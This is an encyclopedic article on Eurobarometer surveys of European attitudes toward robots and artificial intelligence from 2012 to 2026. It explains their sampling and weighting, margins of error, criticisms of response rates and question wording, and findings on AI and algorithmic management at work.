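# Eurobarometer surveys of European public attitudes toward artificial intelligence

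## How a Eurobarometer survey is made

Eurobarometer is the European Commission's programme of public opinion surveys in the member states of the European Union. The Commission, the EU's executive body, began it in 1974. According to the European Parliament's *What is Eurobarometer*, the original aim was to "reveal Europeans to themselves". The Parliament has run its own series under the same name since 2007. The Commission has asked about robots since 2012 and about artificial intelligence since 2017.

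The programme has three main branches. According to the European Commission's *Eurobarometer*, the Standard Eurobarometer appears twice a year and is based on about 1,000 face-to-face interviews per country. It tracks opinion on the EU and its institutions over time. A Special Eurobarometer is a numbered report on one subject, requested by a department of the Commission (a directorate-general, or DG). The main surveys on robots and AI are all Special Eurobarometers. Flash surveys are quicker and narrower, and often use telephone interviews. For the European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer 566 (Consumer Behaviour in the Energy Transition)*, interviewers phoned adults who help choose their household's energy supplier.

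| Report | Interviews | Sample size | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Eurobarometer 382 | February–March 2012 | about 26,800 | Robots |
| Special Eurobarometer 427 | November–December 2014 | about 27,800 | Robots, driverless cars and civil drones |
| Special Eurobarometer 460 | 18–27 March 2017 | about 27,900 | Digitisation and automation in daily life |
| Special Eurobarometer 554 | 25 April–22 May 2024 | 26,415 | AI and the future of work |
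| Special Eurobarometer on the Digital Decade | February–March 2026 | about 1,000 in most countries | Digital policy, including the regulation of AI |

Special Eurobarometer 554 came out in February 2025, hence the name "2025 survey", but its interviews date from the spring of 2024.

A Special Eurobarometer usually shares its round of interviews, called a wave, with other subjects. GESIS's *Eurobarometer 101.4* (2025), an entry in the German social-science archive that keeps the data, lists three subjects for the wave behind the 2025 survey: the rule of law for the justice department, AI at work for the employment department, and energy policy for the energy department. GESIS's *Eurobarometer 87.1* lists the March 2017 questions on automation fourth, after the European elections, tobacco and climate change, and before coach travel. GESIS's *Eurobarometer 77.1* lists the 2012 robot questions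 first. Earlier questions can affect the answers to later ones, so respondents did not approach the subject in the same frame of mind each time.

DG Employment requested the 2025 survey, and DG Communication coordinated it. The polling company Verian, formerly Kantar Public, carried it out through national institutes. The European Commission's *Eurobarometer 101.4 (2024)* (2025) lists these institutes, including the Austrian Gallup institute in Vienna and Taloustutkimus in Helsinki. The published report carries a notice that its interpretations are its authors' and not the Commission's. But the Commission does choose the subject, and for that reason Haverland, de Ruiter and Van de Walle, who study how it uses these surveys, suspect that the Special Eurobarometer may be less neutral than it looks.

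### From the map to the doorstep

The technical annex of Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2024) explains how Verian selected its 26,415 respondents. The target population is people aged 15 and over who hold the nationality of an EU country and live in one of the 27 member states. This excludes residents without EU nationality, however long they have lived in the EU.

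Verian divides each country into strata, by region and then by how urban the area is. A stratum with more inhabitants aged 15 and over gets more sampling points, which are the small areas where interviewers work. Verian draws these points at random, and a place with twice the population has twice the chance of selection. Within each point, Verian draws a random map coordinate and looks up the nearest address. The interviewer starts there and follows a "random route", calling at every Nth address.

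People who answer the door differ from people who are out, so a script on the interviewer's device selects whom to interview. If two people aged 15 or over live in the household, it picks either the one who answered or the other. If there are three, a third of the time it picks the one who answered, and otherwise it picks the younger or the older of the other two with equal probability. It uses the same method for four. If there are five, the interviewer asks for the person who had the most recent birthday. If nobody answers or the chosen person is busy, the interviewer comes back up to three times.

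Interviewers do not mention the Commission beforehand but may name it afterwards if asked. Most interviews took place in people's homes. In Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Finland and Malta, some were by video link, which the annex counts as face-to-face.

Three countries recruit respondents differently. In Sweden and Finland, the institutes draw addresses from the address or population register and telephone the households. The Netherlands has no comprehensive register with telephone numbers, so the Dutch institute dials randomly generated mobile and landline numbers. The Dutch sample is also unclustered, so respondents are scattered across the country instead of grouped around sampling points.

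After the interviews, Verian weights each national sample to match the country's population on gender by age, region and degree of urbanisation. If the sample has too few young men from one region, for example, each of their answers counts for a little more. Verian then combines the national results into an EU average, weighting each country by its population aged 15 and over. It does not weight by education, which is relevant to one of the criticisms below.

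The published weights for the 2017 wave also don't adjust for household size. Interviewers speak to only one person per household, so someone who lives alone is certain to be chosen once the interviewer reaches the address, while someone in a household of four has a one in four chance. A design weight would correct for this, but the European Commission's *Eurobarometer 87.1* (2022) notes that the data come without one. Weighting by age probably reduces the imbalance, since many people who live alone are old.

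### How much a difference of one point means

A sample gives an estimate, and the usual way to state its precision is a 95% margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed share and n is the number of interviews. The margin is widest when p is 50%. For a national sample of 1,000, it is then 3.1 percentage points, so a result of 50% is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 47% to 53%.

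For a sample of 26,415, the same formula gives a margin of 0.6 points. That is too small for the EU average, because the number of interviews in each country is not proportional to its population. In a wave for the European Parliament in early 2024, the institutes interviewed 1,521 people in Germany (Eurobarometer, *Informationsblatt Deutschland*, 2024) and 500 in Cyprus (Eurobarometer, *ΕΡΕΥΝΑ ΓΙΑ ΤΟ EK, ΑΝΟΙΞΗ 2024*, 2024). Germany has roughly ninety times as many inhabitants aged 15 and over as Cyprus, but had only three times as many interviews. Each German answer therefore has to count about thirty times as much as a Cypriot one for the EU average to be correct, which makes the average depend heavily on a few thousand people.

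The statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the size of an equally weighted sample that would be just as precise. When the weights differ only between countries, it reduces to

effective sample = 1 / Σ(P² / n)

where P is a country's share of the EU population aged 15 and over, n is its number of interviews, and the sum runs over all 27 countries. Take 1,500 interviews for Germany, 500 each for Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta, and 1,000 everywhere else, which adds up to 26,000 and so comes close to the real total. Germany, with about 19% of the population, contributes 0.19² / 1,500, or 0.000024. France, with just under 15%, contributes 0.000022 and Italy 0.000018. Malta's contribution is too small to matter. The 27 terms add up to about 0.00009, and the effective sample is therefore about 11,000. At that size the margin is 0.9 points, the same figure that stands in the annex's own table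 for 11,000 interviews. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland account for roughly nine tenths of the sum, so another thousand interviews in small countries would hardly sharpen the EU average at all.

The difference between two survey results is subject to the error in both. Two independent margins of 0.9 points combine to √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.3 points, so a one-point change between surveys can't be distinguished from no change. The one-point rise since 2017 in favourable views of robots and AI at work is within this margin. Rounding can also exaggerate a change, since 61.4% and 61.6% appear in print as 61% and 62%. For a single country with 1,000 interviews in each survey, a change has to exceed about 4.4 points to fall outside the margin.

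Even 1.3 is on the low side, because people who live around the same sampling point tend to resemble one another, so ten interviews in one neighbourhood provide less information than ten scattered ones. Weighting for age and region also reduces precision somewhat. Results are much less precise for questions put only to part of the sample. Eurobarometer warns that fewer than 100 employers and managers answered in each of eight countries, including Spain and Poland. With 50 respondents, the margin of error for a result of 50% is almost 14 percentage points.

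### Kinds of question

Question wording can change a result by far more than a point or two, and none of this arithmetic accounts for it. Much of what the surveys report about AI comes from agreement questions, in which the interviewer reads out a statement and asks how far the respondent agrees. One statement in the 2025 survey is that robots and AI "are a good thing for society, because they help people do their jobs".

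Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. Suppose one respondent in ten agrees with everything and the others split evenly. Then 55% will agree with a statement, and 55% will also agree with its opposite. A questionnaire that contains only one of the two statements will show a false majority. Including both exposes the problem, and the 2025 survey does include statements unfavourable to robots, such as that they steal people's jobs. The interviewers also varied the order of the statements between respondents, which evens out the effect of order but does not reduce acquiescence.

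The statement about society has a further weakness, since it combines a judgment with a reason for it. Someone who thinks that robots help at home but harm society has no good answer. Other statements involve no trade-off, such as the statement that a technology requires careful management, and it is hard to imagine who would disagree with that.

A trade-off question makes the respondent choose between two positions, each stated with a drawback. Respondents can't simply agree with a statement, so the answer indicates something about their priorities. But the results depend more on how the two positions are described. If one drawback sounds vague and the other painful, people will shift toward the position with the vague one. Some respondents will also pick a side on a matter they had never considered. The 2026 survey included a trade-off question about the regulation of AI.

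A third difficulty is comparing results over time. The 2025 questionnaire marks four of its eleven questions as a "modified trend" from 2017, which means that the Commission compares the answers although the wording, introduction or answer options have changed. The other seven questions were new. Before the first question, respondents heard a definition of AI that named ChatGPT, which did not exist in 2017, as the best-known example. For the question on digital skills, the 2025 survey added "not applicable" as an answer, and the analysts excluded everyone who chose it to keep the figures comparable. This was sensible, but the percentages therefore describe a smaller group than the whole sample. A shift of several points on a modified trend question may reflect a change of opinion, a change of wording, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the published figures alone.

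### Response rates and who declines to answer

The annex defines the response rate as completed interviews divided by all addresses visited, excluding those known to be ineligible but including those whose eligibility is unknown. This strict definition produces lower rates than a looser one would. Verian publishes a rate for each country in each wave.

Response rates became a public issue in December 2019, when the Danish journalist Christian Bennike obtained those for 2016 to 2018. *The Eurobarometer controversy*, a summary of the dispute by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reports that they were often around 14 or 15% in the countries with the lowest rates. Zalan's *EU Commission defends Eurobarometer methodology* gives Finland's rate as 14% in the most recent survey Bennike had. Bennike argued that opponents of the EU refuse more often and that the surveys therefore overstate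 support for it. Hermann Schmitt, a political scientist at Mannheim, told him that nobody can estimate Euroscepticism with a response rate of 15%. The Commission's spokeswoman, Dana Spinant, answered that the survey measures opinion reliably over time, that respondents do not learn at the outset who the client is, and that there is no evidence that participants are friendlier to the EU than people who decline.

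A low response rate does not by itself make a result wrong. Before weighting, the error equals the share of people who did not respond multiplied by the gap in opinion between those who did and those who didn't, which nobody observes. There is no error without a gap, but a gap of 10 points produces an error of 8.5 points at a response rate of 15%, and still 5.5 points at 45%.

Gahner, in *Eurobarometer and Euroscepticism*, looked for indirect signs that low response rates inflate support for the EU. In a 2018 wave, he found no correlation between a country's response rate and its respondents' attachment to the EU. He then compared Eurobarometer with the European Social Survey, an academic survey, and found that countries with low response rates did not stand out as more pro-European in Eurobarometer. This is evidence against inflated support in particular countries, but it can't rule out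 a bias of similar size in every country, and Gahner does not call the evidence conclusive. The foundation adds that its own polls show very similar trends in support for the EU, which gives some reassurance about Eurobarometer's estimates of change over time but rather less about its estimates of how high support is.

In August 2025 the Dutch pollster Maurice de Hond made a more specific charge. He wrote that highly educated people are over-represented in the samples from the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland, the three countries that recruit by telephone. Van Houwelingen took this to the Dutch government in *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD)* (2025), on behalf of Forum voor Democratie, a party hostile to the EU. He also asserted that Verian and its client knew of the problem and preferred continuity to accuracy. Van Weel pointed to the published method in *Antwoord van minister Van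 Weel (Buitenlandse Zaken)* (2025) and declined to judge it. In May 2026 Van Houwelingen proposed in *Motie van het lid Van Houwelingen* that the government rebut the criticism, obtain a reply from the EU and Verian, or stop using the surveys.

The charge is plausible because the weights do not account for education, and it matters for AI results because better-educated respondents view AI more favourably. The effect on the EU average is small, however. If the highly educated were overrepresented by 15 percentage points in all three countries, and were 10 points more favourable than everyone else, the national results would be 1.5 points too high. The three countries together hold about 7.5% of the EU's population aged 15 and over, so the EU average would rise by only about a tenth of a point, though country rankings could be affected more.

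### The charge of leading questions

An older criticism concerns the questions the Commission asks. The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann complained in 1993 of "sunshine questions", worded so that only favourable opinion can show. Höpner and Jurczyk (2012) quoted her in a German article on the blurred line between polling and opinion-making. They extended the case in English in *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line between Research and Propaganda* (2015), which reviewed surveys from 1995 to 2010. They concluded that the selection and framing of questions systematically produced answers in favour of European integration. They found questions that respondents could not understand or lacked the knowledge to answer, unbalanced answer options, leading questions, and cases where a question disappeared after drawing critical answers. They thought it highly unlikely that all this had happened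 by accident.

Spinant's 2019 defence dealt with sampling and does not answer this criticism. The review, however, stops in 2010, before the first robot survey, and covers support for integration, where the Commission has an obvious stake in the answer. Its stake in whether people like robots is less direct, though it is clearer in questions about rules for AI, because the Commission proposes such rules. Unbalanced options and leading questions are the easiest faults on the list to check, since the Commission prints the full questionnaire at the back of each report.

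## From robots to artificial intelligence: the surveys of 2012, 2014 and 2017

The Commission first asked about robots because it wanted Europe to build and use more of them. *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012), the report on the first survey by the pollster TNS Opinion & Social, calls robotics a key technology for competitiveness and blames public doubts partly on "misconceptions and fears". Its introduction says the Commission needed to understand opinion in order "to improve the image of robots and to increase public acceptance". The Commission thus had a preferred answer on robots, as it did on European integration, where Höpner and Jurczyk suspected it of steering responses.

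### What people wanted robots for in 2012

Respondents first heard a robot defined as "a machine which can assist humans in everyday tasks without constant guidance ...", according to *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel's 2019 analysis of all three surveys. The examples that followed were all helpful: a co-worker on the factory floor, a robot cleaner, and search and rescue after disasters. A definition that mentioned armed drones or automated checkouts would probably have drawn less favourable answers. Gnambs and Appel give the same definition for all three surveys, so it may have raised approval in each year, but it can't easily explain a change between them.

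In 2012, 70% of respondents had a positive view of robots and 23% a negative one. Opinion differed widely between north and south. The robotics news site Robohub reported in *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* (2012) that 88% were positive in Sweden and Denmark, while 44% were negative in Greece and 35% in Portugal. The belief that robots steal jobs was more common in countries that the economic crisis had hit hard.

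Respondents also chose areas where robots should have priority and areas where governments should ban them. Space exploration and manufacturing were among the most popular priorities. According to Robohub's *What does the UK public think about robots?* (2013), 64% of British respondents chose military and security uses, 57% manufacturing, 45% space exploration, 36% search and rescue, and 18% health care. British support for military robots was the strongest in Europe.

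Across the EU, 60% of respondents wanted to ban robots from caring for children, the elderly and the disabled. *Attitudinal Change in Elderly Citizens Toward Social Robots* reports that only 3% wanted robots in education or this kind of care, and that 69% would feel uncomfortable if a robot walked their dog. *Views on Using Social Robots in Professional Caregiving* reports that 27% opposed robots in health care.

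Wachsmuth (2018), in *Robots Like Me*, concluded from the 60% that there would be little acceptance of robots in aged care. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questionnaire treated children, the elderly and the disabled as a single category. Respondents who objected to a robot babysitter but would have welcomed a machine that lifts patients could not say so. The 2014 survey asked separately about help and companionship for the elderly. Respondents' comfort with this was low, but slightly higher than with robot surgery.

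### Lower approval in 2014

By the end of 2014, the share with a positive view had fallen six points to 64%. The question had not changed, and the fall is well outside the margin of error for the EU average. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015) reports a fall in every country except Malta.

Opinion on work was less uniform. The share who would be comfortable with a robot assisting them at work fell by 19 points in Slovakia and 11 in Finland, but rose by 12 in Luxembourg and 8 in Austria. Malta's rise of 5 points is within the margin of error for about 500 interviews. Across the EU, the national changes nearly cancelled out.

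As before, 70% agreed that robots steal people's jobs. But Juretzki reported in *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a slide presentation for the Commission, that only a little over a third thought a robot could do even part of their own job. Many respondents evidently expected robots to take other people's jobs rather than theirs.

### Artificial intelligence enters the questions

The 2017 survey was broader, covering digital skills, news on social networks, online health care and privacy as well as robots. Interviewers spoke face to face with 27,901 people in the 28 countries then in the EU. (*Do People Trust in Robot-Assisted Surgery?* wrongly describes it as a telephone survey.) The general questions now referred to "robots and artificial intelligence" instead of just "robots".

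| Share of respondents | 2012: robots | 2014: robots | 2017: robots and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive overall view | 70% | 64% | 61% |
| Agree: a good thing for society | 76% | 72% | 68% |
| Agree: they steal people's jobs | 70% | 70% | 72% |
| Agree: they require careful management | 91% | 89% | 88% |

The two favourable measures fell by 8 or 9 points over five years, while the two about jobs and management hardly changed. Most people who approved of robots must therefore also have thought that robots steal jobs. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, described the 72% as people who "fear" that robots may steal jobs. But respondents had only agreed with a statement, and agreeing that machines replace workers doesn't show how worried someone is.

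Hardly anyone would reject the statement on careful management, whether they want strict laws or trust engineers to test their own products. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reused it in an online survey of 2,000 Americans in June 2018, and 82% agreed. In the same survey, only 26% had at least a fair amount of confidence in the US federal government to manage AI in the public interest. People can thus support careful management of AI while distrusting the federal government to do it.

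Respondents were much more reserved about particular uses of robots. About a third said they would be happy for robots to help them at work or deliver parcels to their home, according to Innovators Magazine's *Robots prove popular with Europeans*. Respondents rated each use from 1 (totally uncomfortable) to 10 (totally comfortable), so the share of "comfortable" people depends on which scores the analyst counts as comfortable.

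The share of Europeans reported as comfortable with driverless cars depends on which scores count as comfortable. *European Perceptions of Autonomous and Robotized Cars* (Fortunati, Lugano and Manganelli, 2019) reports that comfort with travelling in one rose from 35% in 2014 to 39% in 2017, counting scores of 5 and above, although 5 is in the lower half of the scale. In the same table, 28% of men and 17% of women were comfortable in 2017. These figures average about 22%, not 39%, so they must use a stricter cut-off. By that cut-off, 29% of people aged 15 to 24 were comfortable, compared with 15% of those aged 55 and over.

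Fear for jobs also differed between social groups. In *Digital divide, skills and perceptions on digitalisation in the European Union*, Vasilescu, Serban and colleagues (2020) used cluster analysis to sort the 2017 respondents into groups with similar answers. People in one group rated their digital skills as very poor, seldom used the internet and were very afraid that robots could take their jobs. They tended to be older, with little education and a fairly low income, and were manual workers or not working.

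The 2017 averages include the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. Later reports may recalculate them for the present 27 member states, which can change the results slightly. The UK had about 13% of the EU's population, so if its respondents were 5 points more favourable than everyone else, leaving them out would lower the average by about 0.7 points. The 2012 survey also covered 27 countries, but these included the UK and not Croatia.

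### How large was the decline?

Gnambs and Appel, two psychologists, combined the three surveys to measure the change more carefully. They left out Croatia, which joined the EU only in 2013, and had 80,396 respondents from 27 countries. They calculated a general score from 0 to 9 by adding three answers, each scored from 0 to 3. These were the respondent's overall view of robots, agreement that robots are good for society, and agreement that robots are necessary for hard or dangerous jobs. The score excluded the statements about robots stealing jobs and needing careful management. They analysed comfort with particular uses separately, shifting the original scale down by one so that it also ran from 0 to 9.

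| Average score, 0 to 9 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Comfort with a robot assisting at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Comfort with surgery by a robot | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Comfort with robots helping the elderly | not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Comfort with travel in a driverless car | not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

With samples this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant. Gnambs and Appel therefore relied on a standardised effect size, Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers:

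d = (later average − earlier average) / standard deviation

The standardized change in the general score is (5.79 − 6.20) / 1.93, or −0.21, which they class as small, and the change for help at work is −0.30, which they class as moderate. They point out that experiments designed to change people's attitudes achieve about 0.22 on average, so public opinion had shifted about as much as attitudes usually do in those experiments.

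The decline was largest in countries that had been enthusiastic. The effect was −0.41 in Sweden and −0.28 in Denmark, against −0.07 in Italy and almost zero in Portugal. The Nordic countries still remained the most favourable. In 2017 Denmark averaged 6.80 and Sweden 6.63, compared with 5.40 in France and 4.95 in Greece. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the general score, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest.

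Gnambs and Appel fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Women scored 0.42 points lower than men, a gap as large as the decline since 2012. Each additional year of education added 0.13 points. Age made almost no difference to the general score. The trade body euRobotics (2015) had reported that 74% of young Europeans viewed robots positively in 2014, ten points above the average, but much of that lead probably came from education and occupation. Comfort with driverless cars fell by 0.17 points per decade of age, while comfort with robot surgery rose slightly.

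It is less clear how much of the decline the new wording produced. Gnambs and Appel do not discuss the addition of "artificial intelligence". They did test whether the three answers fit together in the same way in each year and country, a property called measurement invariance, and found that they approximately did. This suggests that the new wording did not affect one answer much more than the others, but if it lowered all three equally, the effect would look like a real change in opinion.

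The general score fell by 0.41 points in total. Nearly half of that fall, 0.19 points, had occurred by 2014, when the questions still concerned only robots, so the introduction of the term AI cannot explain it. The other 0.22 points could reflect cooler feelings about robots, a lower opinion of AI than of robots, or both.

Comfort with a robot's help at work fell by 0.92 points, 0.83 of them after 2014. The question still described a robot and did not mention AI, so a change in its own wording does not explain the drop. The mention of AI in earlier questions could have made respondents more critical, but then comfort with surgery and driverless cars should have fallen too, and it rose slightly. Most plausibly, Europeans became warier of robots at work.

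Gnambs and Appel suggest that media coverage of job losses was responsible, though they had no data on what respondents had read or watched. They also discuss a theory that a technology's drawbacks seem larger as it comes closer. The surgery and driverless-car results don't fit the theory well, since those technologies were also coming closer.

If the Commission had given a random half of its 2017 respondents the old question, the difference between the halves would have measured the effect of the added words. Zhang and Dafoe split their sample in a similar way in their American survey, randomly assigning respondents to read about AI, robots or both.

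### Does experience with robots make people like them?

In all three surveys, people with more exposure to the technology were more favourable. In 2012, 88% of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, compared with 68% of those without (European Commission memo, 2012). In 2014 the figures were 82% and 60%, a result Robohub summed up as "the more people know them the more they like them". *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (European Commission, 2017) found that people who were better informed about digital technology in general, and used it more, approved of it and trusted it more.

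The same figures would appear even if using a robot never changed anyone's mind, so they don't establish the effect that slogan implies. People who like robots are more likely to buy a robot vacuum cleaner. In 2012, 12% of respondents had used a robot, about half of them at home, where the choice was largely their own. At work the employer usually decides, so personal taste matters less, but occupation and education influence both who encounters a robot and who approves of one. Workers who lost their jobs when a robot arrived may never have used it. Part of the gap could also come from the word "robot", if enthusiasts count a household appliance as one and sceptics don't.

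Changes over time don't support the slogan either. Between 2012 and 2014 the share of users grew from one in eight to one in seven, yet approval fell by 6 points among users and by 8 among everyone else, so something other than use was changing opinion in both groups. Even if using a robot added the full 20 points to a person's chance of approving, two more users in every hundred people would have raised the EU average by only 0.4 points.

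Fortunati and colleagues found in the 2014 data that having used a robot made hardly any difference to comfort in a driverless car, after accounting for age, sex, education, place of residence and general attitude to robots. Its standardised coefficient was 0.028, a tenth of the 0.278 for general attitude. Experience could still have an effect, because using a robot may improve someone's general attitude, which may in turn make them more comfortable in a driverless car. Holding attitude constant would remove that effect from the result.

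Studies with actual robots provide some better evidence. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* cites a review by Savela and colleagues, who found positive attitudes more often in studies where participants encountered a real robot than in those that described a hypothetical one. But those studies also differed in their participants and in the robots they used. A firmer answer would require surveying the same people before and after they use a robot, preferably with robots assigned at random. Eurobarometer interviews a new sample each time, so it can't track how individuals' attitudes change.

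## The 2025 survey on AI and the future of work

The Commission's employment department requested the 2025 survey while the EU was completing its first law on algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor or assess work, or to help hire and dismiss workers. Negotiators provisionally agreed on the law, the Platform Work Directive, in February 2024, two months before the interviews began. It gives people who work through digital platforms more information about how software assigns tasks and sets prices. In 2012 the Commission had wanted to improve the image of robots. In 2024 it still wanted businesses to adopt AI, but the introduction to the Eurobarometer report also discusses surveillance, biased decisions and discrimination, and argues that addressing these problems would increase trust and therefore adoption.

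Interviewers first read out a long explanation. It defined digital technologies broadly enough to include smartphones, laptops and video calls, and defined AI as "computer systems capable of performing tasks that typically require human intelligence". The examples of AI included driverless cars, medical diagnosis and writing emails with ChatGPT. Respondents also heard that employers can use AI to monitor and evaluate workers or assign them tasks. This explanation was more balanced than the robot definition in the earlier surveys, which contained only helpful examples.

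The questions that followed were rarely about AI alone. Some concerned "the most recent digital technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", and others "robots and Artificial Intelligence". Someone who values video calls but distrusts chatbots could give a favourable answer to the first kind of question. In the only item that mentioned AI alone, 66% agreed that it is necessary because it can do boring or repetitive jobs.

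### Approval in general

In the survey, 62% of respondents viewed the use of robots and AI in the workplace positively and 32% viewed it negatively. Most opinions were mild. According to Eurobarometer's factsheet, 51% answered "fairly positively" and 24% "fairly negatively", while 11% and 8% chose the stronger options. Denmark was the most favourable country at 86%, followed by Finland at 80% and Sweden at 79%. Greece and Portugal were the least favourable, both at 48%.

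Two thirds of respondents (66%) agreed that robots and AI will destroy more jobs than they create, ranging from 45% in Denmark to 80% in Greece. The same share agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs. As in earlier surveys, a large majority (84%) agreed that the technologies require careful management. Respondents were more divided on whether people should use them more widely outside the workplace, with 48% in favour and 43% against.

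Two results are easy to misread. The first is that 73% agreed that robots and AI increase the pace at which workers complete tasks. This does not necessarily indicate approval, since workers who fear being made to work faster would agree too, and Eurobarometer itself warns of more intense work. The second is that 53% agreed that robots and AI "can be used to make accurate decisions in the workplace", while 38% disagreed. The statement is about what the machines can do, not whether employers should let them decide, although the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) presents the result as support for doing so. In Finland only 32% agreed, the lowest share in the EU, even though four in five Finns approved of robots and AI at work.

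### Eight uses at work

Approval was much lower for most of the specific uses that interviewers read out. The question covered digital technologies, including AI.

| Use in the workplace | Positive | Negative | Most positive country | Least positive country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving workers' safety and security | 67% | 25% | Finland, 85% | Romania, 50% |
| Allocating tasks or managing schedules and shifts | 49% | 44% | Malta, 73% | France, 35% |
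| Collecting, processing and storing workers' personal data | 44% | 49% | Malta, 67% | France, 24% |
| Gathering additional information on job applicants | 43% | 50% | Sweden, 68% | France, 27% |
| Selecting job applicants | 36% | 57% | Malta, 52% | France, 25% |
| Assessing workers' performance | 36% | 57% | Malta, 64% | Germany, 23% |
| Monitoring workers | 31% | 63% | Malta, 63% | Germany, 14% |
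| Automatically firing workers | 16% | 78% | Poland, 33% | Denmark, 2% |

The eight positive shares average 40%, well below the 62% for robots and AI at work in general. For the general question, interviewers gave two examples of robots that perform a task: a machine that operates alongside a surgeon and an automatic supermarket till. Seven of the eight uses in the table are instead things a manager does to workers or applicants. Someone could consistently welcome a surgical robot and object to software that grades surgeons, so the 62% is a poor guide to what Europeans think of algorithmic management.

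The countries most positive about robots and AI in general were often the most opposed to using them to monitor or automatically dismiss workers. Only 19% of Danes and 17% of Swedes viewed monitoring positively, and only 2% and 3% respectively viewed automatic dismissal positively. Romanians and the French were the least likely to agree that robots and AI are good for society (53%), yet 47% of Romanians viewed monitoring positively and 28% viewed automatic dismissal positively. A ranking of countries by their support for AI would therefore vary greatly with the question used.

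The descriptions probably widened the gaps between uses. "Improving" safety implies a good result, while "monitoring workers" gives no reason for the monitoring. Monitoring to prevent accidents would presumably have scored somewhere in between. But 54% of all respondents chose "very negatively" for automatic dismissal, and a gentler description seems unlikely to have won over most of them.

More than six in ten respondents in every country, including Poland, had a negative view of employers using AI to dismiss people automatically. Euronews (2025) reported that a third of Poles think employers should do this, but respondents said only how positively or negatively they viewed it.

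Most respondents were judging practices they had not knowingly encountered. Among people with a current or past job, 24% said their workplace had used digital technologies to monitor workers, 21% to assess performance and 18% to hire people. These figures exclude workplaces where this happened only rarely, because Eurobarometer counts the answer "No, rarely" as a no. Only 49% of employees, and 25% in Greece, said their employer had informed them about such technologies. Experience with AI has grown since then. The European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) reports that 30% of workers use them.

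### Rules for the workplace

All five rules in the survey were popular. Respondents rated how important each would be "in addressing risks and maximizing the benefits" of digital technologies at work.

| Rule | Important |
|---|---|
| Protecting workers' privacy | 82% |
| Involving workers and their representatives in the design and adoption of new technologies | 77% |
| More transparency when employers use digital technologies for personnel decisions | 75% |
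| Prohibiting fully automated decision-making | 74% |
| Limiting the automated monitoring of employees | 72% |

The question was worded as if the rules would address risks and bring benefits, and it did not mention any drawbacks. Respondents could call all five rules important without choosing between them. The results show that few Europeans reject such rules (19% thought a ban on fully automated decisions unimportant), but not how much inconvenience or expense people would accept for them. The share who answered "very important", which was 40% for the ban, is a better indication of commitment.

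The 74% who supported the ban and the 53% who thought machines can make accurate decisions add up to 127%, so at least 27% of respondents must have held both opinions. A person can trust software to be accurate and still want a human to make the final decision, because software that is usually accurate can still be wrong in a particular case, and a worker then needs somebody to appeal to.

Support for rules did not come mainly from people who dislike the technology. People with more education were both more favourable to robots and AI and more likely to call each rule important. Finland and the Netherlands were at the top for privacy (95% and 93%) and for involving workers (both 90%), while Romania was at or near the bottom for both.

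### Age, education and awareness

| Positive view of robots and AI at work | Higher group | Lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 15–24: 74% | 55 and over: 54% |
| End of full-time education | At 20 or later: 71% | At 15 or earlier: 42% |
| Employees' awareness of their employer's use of digital technologies | Aware: 79% | Unaware: 46% |

Many older Europeans left school early, and the published figures cannot separate the effects of age and education because they give percentages for only one characteristic at a time. Age itself may matter little, as Gnambs and Appel found for the earlier surveys. Automatic dismissal is an exception to the usual pattern. Men and women viewed it equally negatively, and people with more education were no more favourable to it than people with less.

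The 33-point gap between aware and unaware employees is the largest of the three. It suggests that employers could win workers over by informing them, though part of the gap surely reflects which employees are aware. Among managers, 74% knew how their employer used digital technologies, compared with 53% of manual workers, and managers may well have chosen the software themselves. Education can't explain the whole gap, however. In the full sample, people who had studied until at least age 20 and those who had left school by 15 differed by 29 points, so even if all aware employees were in the first group and all unaware employees in the second, education would account for only 29 of the 33 points.

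Aware employees agreed more often than other employees with all the statements about robots and AI at work, including the unfavourable ones, although the difference was larger for the favourable ones. Some of them may tend to agree with any statement.

### Did opinion change after 2017?

Eurobarometer's one-page summary highlights the declines in positive views of technology's impact, and the full report compares several more answers with those from 2017.

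| Share of respondents | 2017 survey | 2025 survey | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect of digital technologies on the economy | 75% | 62% | −13 |
| Positive effect on society | 64% | 56% | −8 |
| Positive effect on their quality of life | 67% | 62% | −5 |
| Agree: more jobs will disappear than appear | 74% | 66% | −8 |
| Agree: robots and AI steal people's jobs | 72% | 66% | −6 |
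| Agree: a good thing for society | 68% | 63% | −5 |
| Agree: they require careful management | 88% | 84% | −4 |
| Positive view of robots and AI (2017: in general; 2025: at work) | 61% | 62% | +1 |

The 2025 survey modified all of these trend questions, some more seriously than others. Taken at face value, the results would be an odd combination, with Europeans becoming more pessimistic about the economic effects of technology but less afraid for their jobs, while their overall opinion stayed the same.

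The last row is the weakest comparison. The 2017 question was about robots and AI in general, while the 2025 question was about their use in the workplace. Somebody could like robots in hospitals but dislike them in offices, or the reverse. The description of a robot also changed to include the supermarket till, which many people associate with lost jobs. Eurobarometer acknowledges the change in the question in a footnote, but still describes perceptions as "broadly stable". The one-point difference can't establish that, because the new wording could have offset a real change in opinion in either direction.

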